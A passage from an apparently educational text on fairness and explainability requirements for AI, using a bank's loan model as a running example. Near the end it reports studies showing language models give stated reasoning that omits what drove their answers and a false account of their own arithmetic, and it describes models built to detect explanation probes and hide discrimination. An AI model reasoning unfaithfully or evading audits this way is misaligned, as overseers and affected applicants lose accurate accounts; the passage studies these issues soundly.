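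An ordinary threshold breaks this rule because two nearly identical applicants may score just above and just below it, making one certain to be flagged and the other certain not to be. Meeting the rule requires some randomness near the threshold, which a bank might find hard to explain to customers. It also requires a measure of distance between applicants, so somebody has to decide how closely a nurse on a short contract resembles a nurse on a permanent one. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal to let a human arbiter judge similarity, but the arbiter would still have to decide how similar the two nurses are.

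### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

In the table, men and women have the same precision and the same true positive rate (TPR), yet their false positive rates (FPR) are far apart. Arithmetic forces this gap. In a group of N applicants with base rate p, the model correctly flags TPR × p × N defaulters. Each correct flag comes with (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones on average. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of good payers, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate:

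FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × TPR

- Women: (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.6 = 10%
- Men: (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) × 0.6 = 26.7%

These match the counts in the table. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to show that equal precision and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ. The bank could look for a model for men that still caught 60% of defaulters but wrongly flagged only 10% of good payers. It would make 240 correct flags and 60 wrong ones, for a precision of 80%. Error rates would then be equal for men and women, but a flagged man would have an 80% risk of defaulting and a flagged woman a 60% risk. An officer who noticed this would have a reason to treat flagged men more harshly.

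Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that black and white defendants labelled high risk were about equally likely to reoffend, and both claims were true. Among 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a score that meets Northpointe's standard cannot also meet ProPublica's.

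The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the model predicts perfectly. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that these are the only exceptions for risk scores that must be calibrated, meaning that, for example, 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 default. With a simple flag, the conflict could also be avoided if the model never flagged a good payer. The formula would then give a false positive rate of zero for both groups, even if the model missed 40% of defaulters. But 9% of unflagged women and 21% of unflagged men would default, so the absence of a flag would mean a different risk for each group.

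Demographic parity also conflicts with the other group definitions. A model with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% for both sexes would flag 20% of the women and 30% of the men. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) explains that forcing these shares to be equal causes errors. If the bank flagged 30% of each sex, even the best possible model would be wrong about at least 10% of the women and 10% of the men, because 20% of the women and 40% of the men default.

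The conflict matters less when the groups' base rates are close. On the bank's ordinary loans, with a precision of 40% and a true positive rate of 60%, base rates of 10% and 11.5% give false positive rates of 10% and 11.7%, a difference within the two-point limit. In experiments on five real datasets, Bell and Bynum (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, likewise found that many models satisfied both equal precision and equal error rates if a small margin of error was allowed, even with a moderate difference in base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. Base rates can differ by a useful amount and still be close enough, but 20% and 40% are too far apart.

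Adding more definitions to the requirement does not settle whether the system is fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of fairness checks and still fail another. For example, the bank might flag equal shares of men and women at its present threshold but very unequal shares at a slightly higher one. The theorem holds even when base rates are equal. However, it treats every statistical difference between groups as a possible violation, including differences nobody would object to. The result gives the bank a reason to say which gaps matter instead of certifying the system as "fair".

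### Choosing a definition, or changing the base rates

One way to choose a fairness measure is to ask which mistake does the most harm. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) applies an argument by the philosopher Stefan Buijsman to loans. Buijsman follows John Rawls, who judged institutions by how they treat the worst off, and would pick the measure that best tracks the finances of the worst-off group. Simulation studies suggest that applicants lose the most from a loan they get and cannot repay. A bank that accepted this would equalise the share of defaulters its model misses across groups, which also equalises the true positive rate.

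The bank's present requirement instead protects good payers whom it might refuse. Whether it is worse to refuse a good payer or to lend to someone who defaults depends on the loan. A family that defaults on a large loan could lose its home, while a plumber who is refused a small one might be unable to replace a van and lose work. The argument is still useful because it gives the bank something to investigate and a reason it can state to the people affected.

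Choosing a definition also requires deciding whether to accept the base rates as they are. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) contrasts breast cancer, where 99% of cases occur in women, with college entrance exams, where differences between ethnic groups may come from unequal opportunities. A cancer model should reflect the difference in base rates. A college that wants to correct past injustice may prefer to assume equal base rates, which leads to demographic parity. Lending is a harder case. If men default more often because a local factory closed, the cause may be unjust, but giving men loans they cannot repay will not correct the injustice.

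Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects to treating a single decision as the whole problem. He recommends reducing the social disparities that lead to different base rates, and reducing the harm to people who receive an unfavourable decision. The bank can do little about wages, but it could offer flagged applicants a smaller loan or a second review instead of a refusal. The error rates would be as unequal as before, so the mathematical result would still hold, but each error would be less serious. This may help applicants more than moving errors from one group to another.

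Base rates might also respond to the system itself. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) models people who decide how to behave partly based on how an institution will classify them. In its design, the institution first equalises error rates, then adjusts rewards or penalties until both groups behave alike. Precision and error rates can then both be equal across groups. However, the same decision may have different consequences for different groups. For example, the bank might charge flagged men a higher interest rate than flagged women. The design also assumes that people choose the outcome, but borrowers who default because they fall ill will not respond to incentives.

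### How data make a model unfair

Training reduces total error, so a large group has more influence on the model than a small one. If 45,000 of the bank's 50,000 past loans went to men, predicting 1% more of the men's loans correctly would fix 450 errors, while predicting 5% more of the women's loans correctly would fix only 250. When a model cannot do both, training improves its predictions for the men. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed an engineer whose team had this problem in Ecuador. The team's data came from the United States and did not match the local black population, and the model kept making mistakes about black people.

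Collecting more records will not make a model fairer if the labels are biased. A bank that trained a model on its loan officers' past decisions would teach it to repeat their prejudices. Repayment is a better label, but the bank has repayment records only for people who received loans. If officers required unusually strong finances from women, the bank cannot tell from its records how women with ordinary finances would have repaid.

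Staff may also record the same behaviour differently. One branch might mark a loan as defaulted after 60 days without payment, and another after 120. Customers of the stricter branch would then appear to be worse borrowers, and a model with branch as an input would flag more of them. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) analyses this effect, called label bias, in criminal justice. Courts want to predict crime, but the data record arrests, and police make more arrests where they patrol more.

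Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra information can make predictions worse. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer crimes and so is less likely to commit another, but may be more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime. The researchers tested this on 25,918 felony cases, but had to simulate the actual crimes because no dataset contains them. The result depends on how strongly they assumed that neighbourhood affects crime, and a developer with real data would have to make the same kind of assumption. The base rates in the COMPAS dispute have the same weakness because they also count arrests rather than crimes.

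In a well-known case, American hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex needs. Its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, as a stand-in for illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the algorithm therefore gave them lower scores. Correcting the disparity would have raised the black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

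A fairness check that used cost as the outcome could have missed this. Changing the target can help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares how models learn from black and white patients' data. Among high-risk patients, the two groups differed significantly when the target was cost, but not when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Differences remained among lower-risk patients even with the new target. The bank would face a similar choice if it trained its model to predict profit instead of default, because a customer who pays many late fees can be profitable.

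### Deleting the protected attribute

Hardt and colleagues consider removing sex from the data an ineffective way to stop a model from discriminating by sex, because other fields can reveal the missing one. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes, for example, that postcodes can be highly correlated with ethnicity.

Part-time work could have this effect in the loan data. Say that 40% of the women who would repay work part time, but only 10% of the men, and that the model wrongly flags 20% of good payers who work part time and 5% of those who work full time:

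- Women: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%
- Men: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%

The gap is 4.5 points, more than twice the limit, although the model was never given anyone's sex. The bank could also remove working hours, but they may really indicate ability to repay, and job titles would still reveal much of the same information. Deleting attributes sometimes helps, and one of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees found a model fairer after removing gender and city. But the team could only know this by comparing results for different groups, which requires the deleted attributes.

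Laws meant to prevent discrimination can also make it harder to detect, because they can stop a lender from collecting the data it needs to compare how its model treats different groups. In the United States, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbid lenders from asking applicants for non-mortgage consumer loans about their race or sex. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, though the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias.

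A bank without data on applicants' sex might guess it from their first names. Wrong guesses make the gap between men and women look smaller. If the two groups are equal in size and 10% of guesses are wrong at random, the measured gap is only 80% of the true one. A true gap of 2.4 points would appear as 1.9, and the system would pass a test that it should fail.

### What developers do about fairness

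Most of the 26 practitioners whom Boufaied and colleagues interviewed do not measure such gaps. Their projects covered 23 countries. The recruitment messages did not mention fairness, so the sample should not favour people especially interested in it. Many initially confused fairness with accuracy. One said of a COVID-19 dataset that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". But a model with high average accuracy can still perform poorly for a small group, as the loan model did, with 92.5% overall but 70% for self-employed applicants.

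| Topic | What the practitioners reported |
|---|---|
| Measurement | 3 used explicit fairness measures, 11 used ordinary performance measures instead, and 12 did little or no evaluation |
| Documentation | 10 had no official record of fairness requirements |
| Techniques | 11 used no technique to promote fairness |
| Fairness against performance, usability and deadlines | 16 left fairness out of the decision, 6 treated it as negotiable, and 4 put it first |
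| Fairness against new features | 16 put features first |

One interviewee called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Another said the project had no fairness requirement, so there was no trade-off to make. That answer suggests that even an imperfect requirement is useful in practice, because it gives a team under pressure something to weigh against a deadline.

The counts probably exaggerate how much fairness is neglected in fields such as lending. Some interviewees worked on remote sensing, wireless communication or traffic prediction, where fairness to protected groups may hardly matter. Only three listed finance or banking as their field. One of them put fairness before new features, and another said that colleagues discussed fairness requirements only in internal meetings and did not document them. But the interviewers explained fairness to people who did not know the term, so those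 people's later answers may suggest more awareness of fairness than they have in their daily work.

The terms are confusing even for specialists. Boufaied and colleagues introduce demographic parity and statistical parity as one definition, but later describe them as two that are hard to satisfy together. A written requirement should therefore state the formula and the groups, as the bank's does, instead of relying on the definition's name.

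### Correcting a model before, during and after training

Before training, developers can change the data by collecting more records from a small group, repeating the ones they have, or giving them more weight. If each woman's loan counted nine times, the 5,000 women would have as much influence as the 45,000 men. But the bank would still have data on only 5,000 women, and the model might learn chance patterns in their histories. Seven of Boufaied and colleagues' interviewees reported techniques applied to the data, while only two reported techniques applied to the model.

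Changing the data can also make a model seem fairer than it is. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 hiring study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled the data so that both groups had equal base rates. The result seemed to reach parity on traditional measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers measured it with data from audit studies, in which investigators typically send employers matched applications that differ in a protected attribute. A likely reason is that traditional measures compare a model with recorded hiring decisions, which may themselves be biased.

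Another approach is to remove all information about group membership from the data. Smola and Smola proved that this cannot work perfectly when base rates differ between groups. Features that carry no information about the group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also carry no information about the outcome. Developers can remove some of the group information, but the larger the difference in base rates, the more fairness they must give up for the same predictive power.

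During training, developers can add a penalty for unfairness to the error that training reduces. For the bank, this might be the gap between men's and women's false positive rates, multiplied by a number that sets how much the gap matters. Developers can also train many models and choose among them. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments showed that models with nearly equal test scores can behave very differently, which is a risk when the data change but here gives developers a chance to find a fairer model. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) finds that deliberately searching among about equally accurate models produces a much fairer one than picking at random. It advises companies to allow the largest loss of accuracy that their business can accept when they search. The bank should then check the chosen model on its separate test set, as it would after choosing a model for accuracy.

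After training, developers can change how they use the model's output without changing the model itself. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this for any model if the developer knows each person's group. On the riskier loan, the bank could cancel 250 of the 400 flags on men at random. Of the remaining 150, about 90 would be right and 60 wrong, so the men's false positive rate would fall from 26.7% to 10%, the same as the women's. But the system would then catch only 22.5% of male defaulters and fail its accuracy requirement. A separate, higher threshold for men would usually reduce accuracy less, because it would cancel the flags on the least risky men first.

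To equalise both error rates, the developer may need to combine thresholds with random choices, and then two people with the same score can get different decisions. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) studies this problem using credit scores. When each group had its own most accurate threshold, the gap in equalised odds was 0.28, where zero is ideal. The proposed method closes the gap by making the chance of approval rise smoothly with the score. Depending on the solution, a white applicant with a score of 49.5 was 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as a white applicant with a score of 25. Accuracy was similar across the solutions, so a lender can reduce the arbitrariness without giving up equalised odds.

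Correction after training takes little work, and it can be applied to a model bought from another company. But it deliberately treats applicants differently because of their sex. As Green notes, American law on disparate treatment is meant to prevent this, so the most direct correction may be illegal for a lender.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* examines corrections of this type in eight domains and reports gaps in both demographic parity and equalised odds for each. Using only one measure could hide the damage a correction did on the other. For example, the random cancellation above cuts the share of men flagged from 40% to 15%, which shrinks the gap with women from 20 points to five but widens the gap in true positive rates from zero to 37.5 points.

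### Fairness after release

A system that is fair at release can become unfair without any change to the model or its thresholds. For example, the model might wrongly flag 8% of salaried good payers and 20% of self-employed ones, whatever their sex. At release, 10% of the good payers of each sex are self-employed, so both sexes have a false positive rate of 9.2%. The bank then advertises to women who run small businesses, and the self-employed share of female good payers rises to 40%. Their false positive rate becomes 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 20% = 12.8%, which is 3.6 points above the men's rate and violates the requirement.

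A change in one group's base rate has different effects on different definitions. Take a model with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% for both sexes, and a base rate of 10% for both. It satisfies all three group definitions. If men's base rate doubles and the error rates stay the same, the results are:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 15% | 20% |
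| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 40% | 60% |

Equalised odds still holds, but demographic parity and equal precision both fail. A bank that had promised equal precision would have to adjust its system, which would make the error rates unequal. The choice of definition therefore also determines which changes in the world will require the bank to adjust its system.

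Monitoring has to cover each group separately, since a rise in errors for women may not show in the overall average. The bank can spot the effect of its advertising early by counting self-employed applicants of each sex, but it has to wait for repayment records to measure false positive rates, as it does for accuracy. Corrections made after training also need monitoring, because the bank chose its thresholds using the old relation between scores, sex and repayment.

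### Systems built on language models

A company that buys access to an LLM can change the model's instructions and check its output, but cannot rebalance the training data or add a fairness penalty. An interviewee in Boufaied and colleagues' study tested a chatbot by sending the same query once as a Christian and once as a Muslim, and considered it fair if the results were equal. The bank could test its refusal letters the same way, by changing "Mr" to "Ms" in an applicant's file and comparing the reasons and tone of the two letters.

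This tests individual fairness, where the similar person is the same applicant with a different sex. It would catch a letter that used the title directly, but not one that treated part-time workers or nursery teachers worse, because those details stay the same in both versions. To find such patterns, the bank would have to compare letters sent to many real men and women.

A chatbot's fairness can also depend on how a query is worded. The same interviewee's team rephrased its queries many times because the chatbot behaved differently each time, then picked the versions that made it least sensitive to protected attributes. This is a reasonable way to choose an instruction if the company's software writes every query, as long as the team tests the chosen version on new cases. If customers write the queries, the team is only selecting tests that the system passes, and a customer who phrases a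 question differently may still get an unfair answer.

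## Explainability: giving reasons for an opaque model's output

An applicant whom the bank refuses usually wants to know why, and error rates for men and women do not explain an individual decision. The bank's explainability requirement is meant to let the loan officer give her the main reasons. The developers have to decide what counts as a reason, extract the reasons from a model whose parameters do not show them, and check that they are true. The last step is easy to skip, because a reason can sound sensible even when it has little to do with how the model reached its score.

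### What an explainability requirement has to specify

The requirement "the system must be explainable" leaves out most of what a developer needs to know. According to *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), a system is explainable only with respect to a particular thing to be explained (the explanandum) and a target group. Something or someone must also be able to produce the explanation, whether the system itself, other software or a human expert. *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) adds the context in which people receive the explanation. *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) uses much the same elements, with an explainer giving information that enables an addressee to understand some aspect of a system in a given context.

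*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) turns these elements into a hierarchy of requirements. These include that the explanation must be correct and must measurably help "any representative" of the target group to understand. Nobody could meet the second requirement if it is taken literally, because some applicants will misread even a good letter. A usable requirement would specify what share of the target group has to understand the explanation.

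The purpose of the explanation also needs stating, because it determines which facts are useful. The bank might write three requirements for its loan model:

| Person | What needs explaining | Context and purpose | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant | Why the model flagged her | A letter read at home, to decide whether to correct an error, contest the refusal or apply again | The letter names at most three facts from her file and a change to each that would have removed the flag. In a trial, 80 of 100 readers can pick out which of two altered applications would have escaped it |
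| Developer | How the model treats similar applicants | Several hours at a computer, to find and repair a weakness | After studying the explanation, a developer correctly predicts whether the score will rise or fall in 90% of test alterations |
| Regulator | How the bank built and used the system | An inspection, possibly years later, to check that a decision was lawful | For any past decision, the bank can produce the data, model version and threshold, and an inspector who reruns the case gets the same score |

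A single explanation would not suit all these people. The applicant cannot use a plot of 50,000 scores, and three facts from one file would not help a developer find out why the model scores nurses unfavourably.

The regulator's requirement is mostly about transparency, or how much information people can get about a system. Interpretability is how well a person can follow a model's working by examining the model itself, as an officer can with a small decision tree. A bank that published all its network's parameters would make the model transparent without making it interpretable. It could also keep an interpretable model, such as a small tree, secret. Explainability depends on whether a given person can be helped to understand an output, and a separate program can sometimes provide that help even when nobody can interpret the model.

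Researchers do not use the terms "interpretability", "transparency" and "explainability" consistently. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes one scheme that treats the first two as the same thing, and explainability as something a model achieves through active steps to clarify its working. The paper's own example shows why disclosure is not enough. Anyone can watch an object fall from a table, but how well they understand the fall depends on how much physics they know. The paper also compares checking whether an explanation worked to testing students. The bank's trial with altered applications follows that idea, and it is a better test than asking readers whether they found the letter clear.

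### Where opacity comes from

One source of opacity is the number of parameters that act together. Suppose a loan form has 30 yes-or-no fields. If the model adds a fixed number of points for each field, a loan officer can read the points from a list. If the effect of one field depends on others, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three to consider. A neural network can use all of these combinations at once without recording which ones matter.

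Networks are also hard to explain because they build their own intermediate features, which need not match any human concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a unit in an image network that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. A unit in the loan model might likewise combine short contracts, recent house moves and a spending pattern that bankers have no name for.

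Suppliers can also keep a simple model secret. A credit bureau, for example, might calculate its score with a one-page formula and refuse to disclose it. This kind of opacity is a legal and contractual problem, and technical methods for explaining neural networks do little to address it.

### Shapley values, step by step

Feature attribution is the most common kind of post-hoc explanation, meaning one that a separate method produces after training. It gives each input a number for how much it contributed to an output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used family of such methods. SHAP uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint gain among the members of a team.

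Take a loan score with only two inputs, a short employment contract and high debts:

| | Low debts | High debts |
|---|---|---|
| Long contract | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Short contract | 0.15 | 0.60 |

The inputs interact, so a short contract adds 0.10 to the score of an applicant with low debts but 0.40 to the score of one with high debts. An applicant with a short contract and high debts scores 0.60, while a baseline applicant with neither scores 0.05. The bank wants to know how much each input contributed to the difference of 0.55.

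The method switches the baseline applicant's inputs to the real applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the increases:

- Contract first: the contract adds 0.10 (0.05 to 0.15), then debts add 0.45 (0.15 to 0.60).
- Debts first: debts add 0.15 (0.05 to 0.20), then the contract adds 0.40 (0.20 to 0.60).
- Average for the contract: (0.10 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.25.
- Average for debts: (0.45 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.30.

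The two values add up to 0.55, and the officer would see high debts as the main reason. The interaction accounts for 0.30 of this, which the method splits equally between the two inputs by convention. Neither input causes that part of the score alone, so no measurement could show that a different split was wrong.

Thirty inputs give more than a billion combinations to evaluate, so software usually estimates the averages from a sample, although faster exact methods exist for models made of decision trees.

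The baseline matters even more than the split. Suppose that half of all applicants have neither problem, 40% have only high debts, 5% have only a short contract and 5% have both. Comparing the same applicant with different baselines gives these results:

| Comparison | Score of the comparison | Contract's share | Debts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with neither problem | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
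| Applicant with only a short contract | 0.15 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Applicant with only high debts | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average over all applicants | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.17 |

Comparing her with the average applicant makes her short contract the main reason, because high debts are common and so distinguish her less. Every row uses the same model, applicant and score, and the arithmetic is correct in each. A requirement to show "the main reasons" is therefore incomplete until the bank chooses a baseline. For a refused applicant, the most useful baseline is probably the people whose loans the bank approved.

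She also cannot tell from the attributions what to change. If the threshold were 0.25, paying off her debts would lower her score to 0.15 and a permanent job would lower it to 0.20, so either would remove the flag. Such explanations, called counterfactuals, are easier to act on than "contract 0.29, debts 0.17", and the bank can check them by running the altered application through the model. But there are usually many counterfactuals, and some, such as being ten years older, are useless to the applicant. The bank also should not promise approval in its letter, since it may have retrained the model by the time she reapplies.

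### Tests of attribution methods

An attribution can match what an expert expects without reflecting the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests for this problem in saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly led an image model to its answer. The researchers replaced the model's learned parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. A map that depends on the model should change beyond recognition. Simple gradient maps and a method called Grad-CAM passed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation still outlined the object after the researchers randomized the higher layers. Such a method works rather like an edge detector, and people find its outlines convincing because the object really is in the picture.

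The researchers also trained models on shuffled labels, which left no real relation between picture and answer to learn, and some methods again produced much the same maps. An explanation that passes these tests depends on what the model learned, but it may still be wrong. The tests take little effort, and the bank could run a version by scrambling its loan model and checking whether the stated reasons change.

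Explanation methods that pass tests can still contradict one another. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they often encountered conflicting explanations. The researchers then compared six popular methods on several datasets, including one of German loan applicants, and found that the methods frequently differed on which features mattered most and even on whether a feature raised or lowered the output. Practitioners had no principled way to resolve these disagreements and tended to choose the method they knew best or the explanation that fitted their intuition, which defeats the purpose of using an explanation to discover something unexpected.

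Explanation methods sometimes disagree only because they measure different things. In the two-input loan score, removing only the contract problem lowers the score by 0.40, and removing only the debt problem lowers it by 0.45. These figures differ from the Shapley values and add up to more than the whole score, yet both calculations are correct. The danger is that a bank can try several methods and send the applicant whichever result looks best.

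Developers can also deliberately design a model to mislead explanation methods. Many attribution methods query the model about artificial applicants, made by mixing one person's details with another's, and some of these combinations would never occur in real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated on a sensitive attribute except when they detected artificial cases. The explanations then often ranked a harmless feature as the most important. A regulator should therefore not accept attributions from a lender as proof that its model ignores ethnicity.

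Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are complete, meaning the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline, and linear, meaning the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of each model's attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients, another common method, have both properties. For sufficiently flexible models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than guessing at some basic questions about how the output responds to a small change in an input.

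Suppose a model scores loan applications, and higher scores are worse. The score is 0.10 for a typical loan of €5,000 and 0.30 for the €12,000 that an applicant requests, with everything else equal. A complete attribution method must attribute +0.20 to the amount. This attribution depends only on the scores at those two amounts, so the applicant can't conclude from it that asking for slightly less would help. The score at €11,000 could be 0.25 or 0.35, and the attribution would be the same. If it were 0.35, asking for €1,000 less would make her result worse.

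The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not mean that attributions are usually wrong. A model that adds fixed points for each field cannot behave this way. For well-defined questions, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest simply querying the model. The bank can enter €11,000 and look at the score. That is another reason to base the applicant's letter on counterfactuals and keep attributions for developers, who can treat them as leads to investigate.

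### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that lenders and courts should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasons that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong for some cases. If it always matched the model, it would be a simpler version of the model and could replace it. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation that produced the output.

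Rudin's evidence includes a model for predicting arrests that consists of a few rules about age, sex and past offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, the court risk score from the fairness dispute, whose formula is a trade secret. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain opaque models of home loans. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model that performed about as well as the opaque ones. The loss of accuracy may not always be this small. The argument is strongest for data such as loan records, in which each field already means something to a person.

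Even interpretable models have limits. A decision tree that is easy to follow with eight questions becomes hard to follow with 800. An officer might also read a rule correctly but misunderstand the reason for it. The rule "two attached payslips add three points" is clear, but an officer can't tell from it that clerks used to request the second payslip only when they were worried.

A rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a doctor, so an interpretable image model has to learn more meaningful features. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) designed a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with parts of training pictures, so a user can see which beak it matched. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) replied in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* that the network's measure of similarity can differ from a person's. Changes too small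 for people to notice altered which parts it matched. Interpretable models are limited for text too, since a list of weighted words can sort complaints by topic but cannot draft a refusal letter. The bank could therefore follow Rudin's advice for its loan model but would still depend on an opaque LLM for the letters.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not help the loan officer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw a simple model's formula could predict its output better. But they were no better at deciding when to follow it, and they were worse at noticing serious mistakes, such as an implausible price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected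 that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment's odd features.

Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues studied people who judged reviews and answered law-school test questions with an AI system about as accurate as they were. People working with the system did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. It made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right. A bank officer who sees three reasons beside a flag may be less inclined to overrule it. The bank wants the opposite, because about 60% of flagged applicants would repay.

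The results are better when an explanation makes an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave 731 people mazes to solve with an AI system's advice. On hard mazes, a highlighted route that people could quickly verify made them less likely to accept a wrong answer. "You listed debts of €30,000" is easier to check than "Contract 0.29", because the officer can compare the debts with the file and find, for example, that a clerk typed an extra zero.

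None of these experiments used loan officers, and results from a few minutes of maze tasks may not apply to a year of handling applications. The bank can measure the effect itself by giving officers past cases with known outcomes, half with reasons and half without, and counting how many wrong flags they overrule in each half.

### Stated reasoning in language models

Many recent LLMs write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. These steps read like an explanation of the answer, but *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that they can omit what determined it. In one experiment, the right answer to every example in the prompt was "A". Models often switched to "A" on new questions and justified it with reasons that never mentioned the pattern.

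In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to models trained to reason at length. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, and selected the cases in which the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The design is convincing because the researchers knew what had changed the answer without looking inside the model.

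However, models can easily use hints like these without writing out any steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave models hints that were useful only if they worked through them. Its report *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) found that the models then almost always revealed the hint in their reasoning. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long calculation, where the model needs the steps, than about a bias that takes effect at once, such as a preference for applicants with certain names.

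The problem also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. These percentages are out of date because newer models have replaced all the ones tested, but the bank can reuse the tests on whichever model it buys.

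Researchers can also look for evidence inside an LLM instead of relying on the text it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) broke the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku into features that people could often interpret, and traced how these affected one another. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". Replacing that feature with the one for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

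The same study found that the model's explanation of its own arithmetic was false. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the rough total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it got 95, the model's answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's descriptions, and learned to add separately. The tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and each prompt took considerable expert work. The method can help a developer investigate a recurring fault, but a bank could not use it to explain thousands of letters a month.

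A more immediate risk is that the LLM will guess at the reasons it gives in refusal letters. If the bank gives it only an applicant's file and the word "flagged", it will write a plausible reason without any information about how the loan model reached that result. The bank's software should calculate the reasons from the loan model, instruct the LLM only to phrase them, and then check that every reason in the letter matches one it supplied.

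### What the law requires

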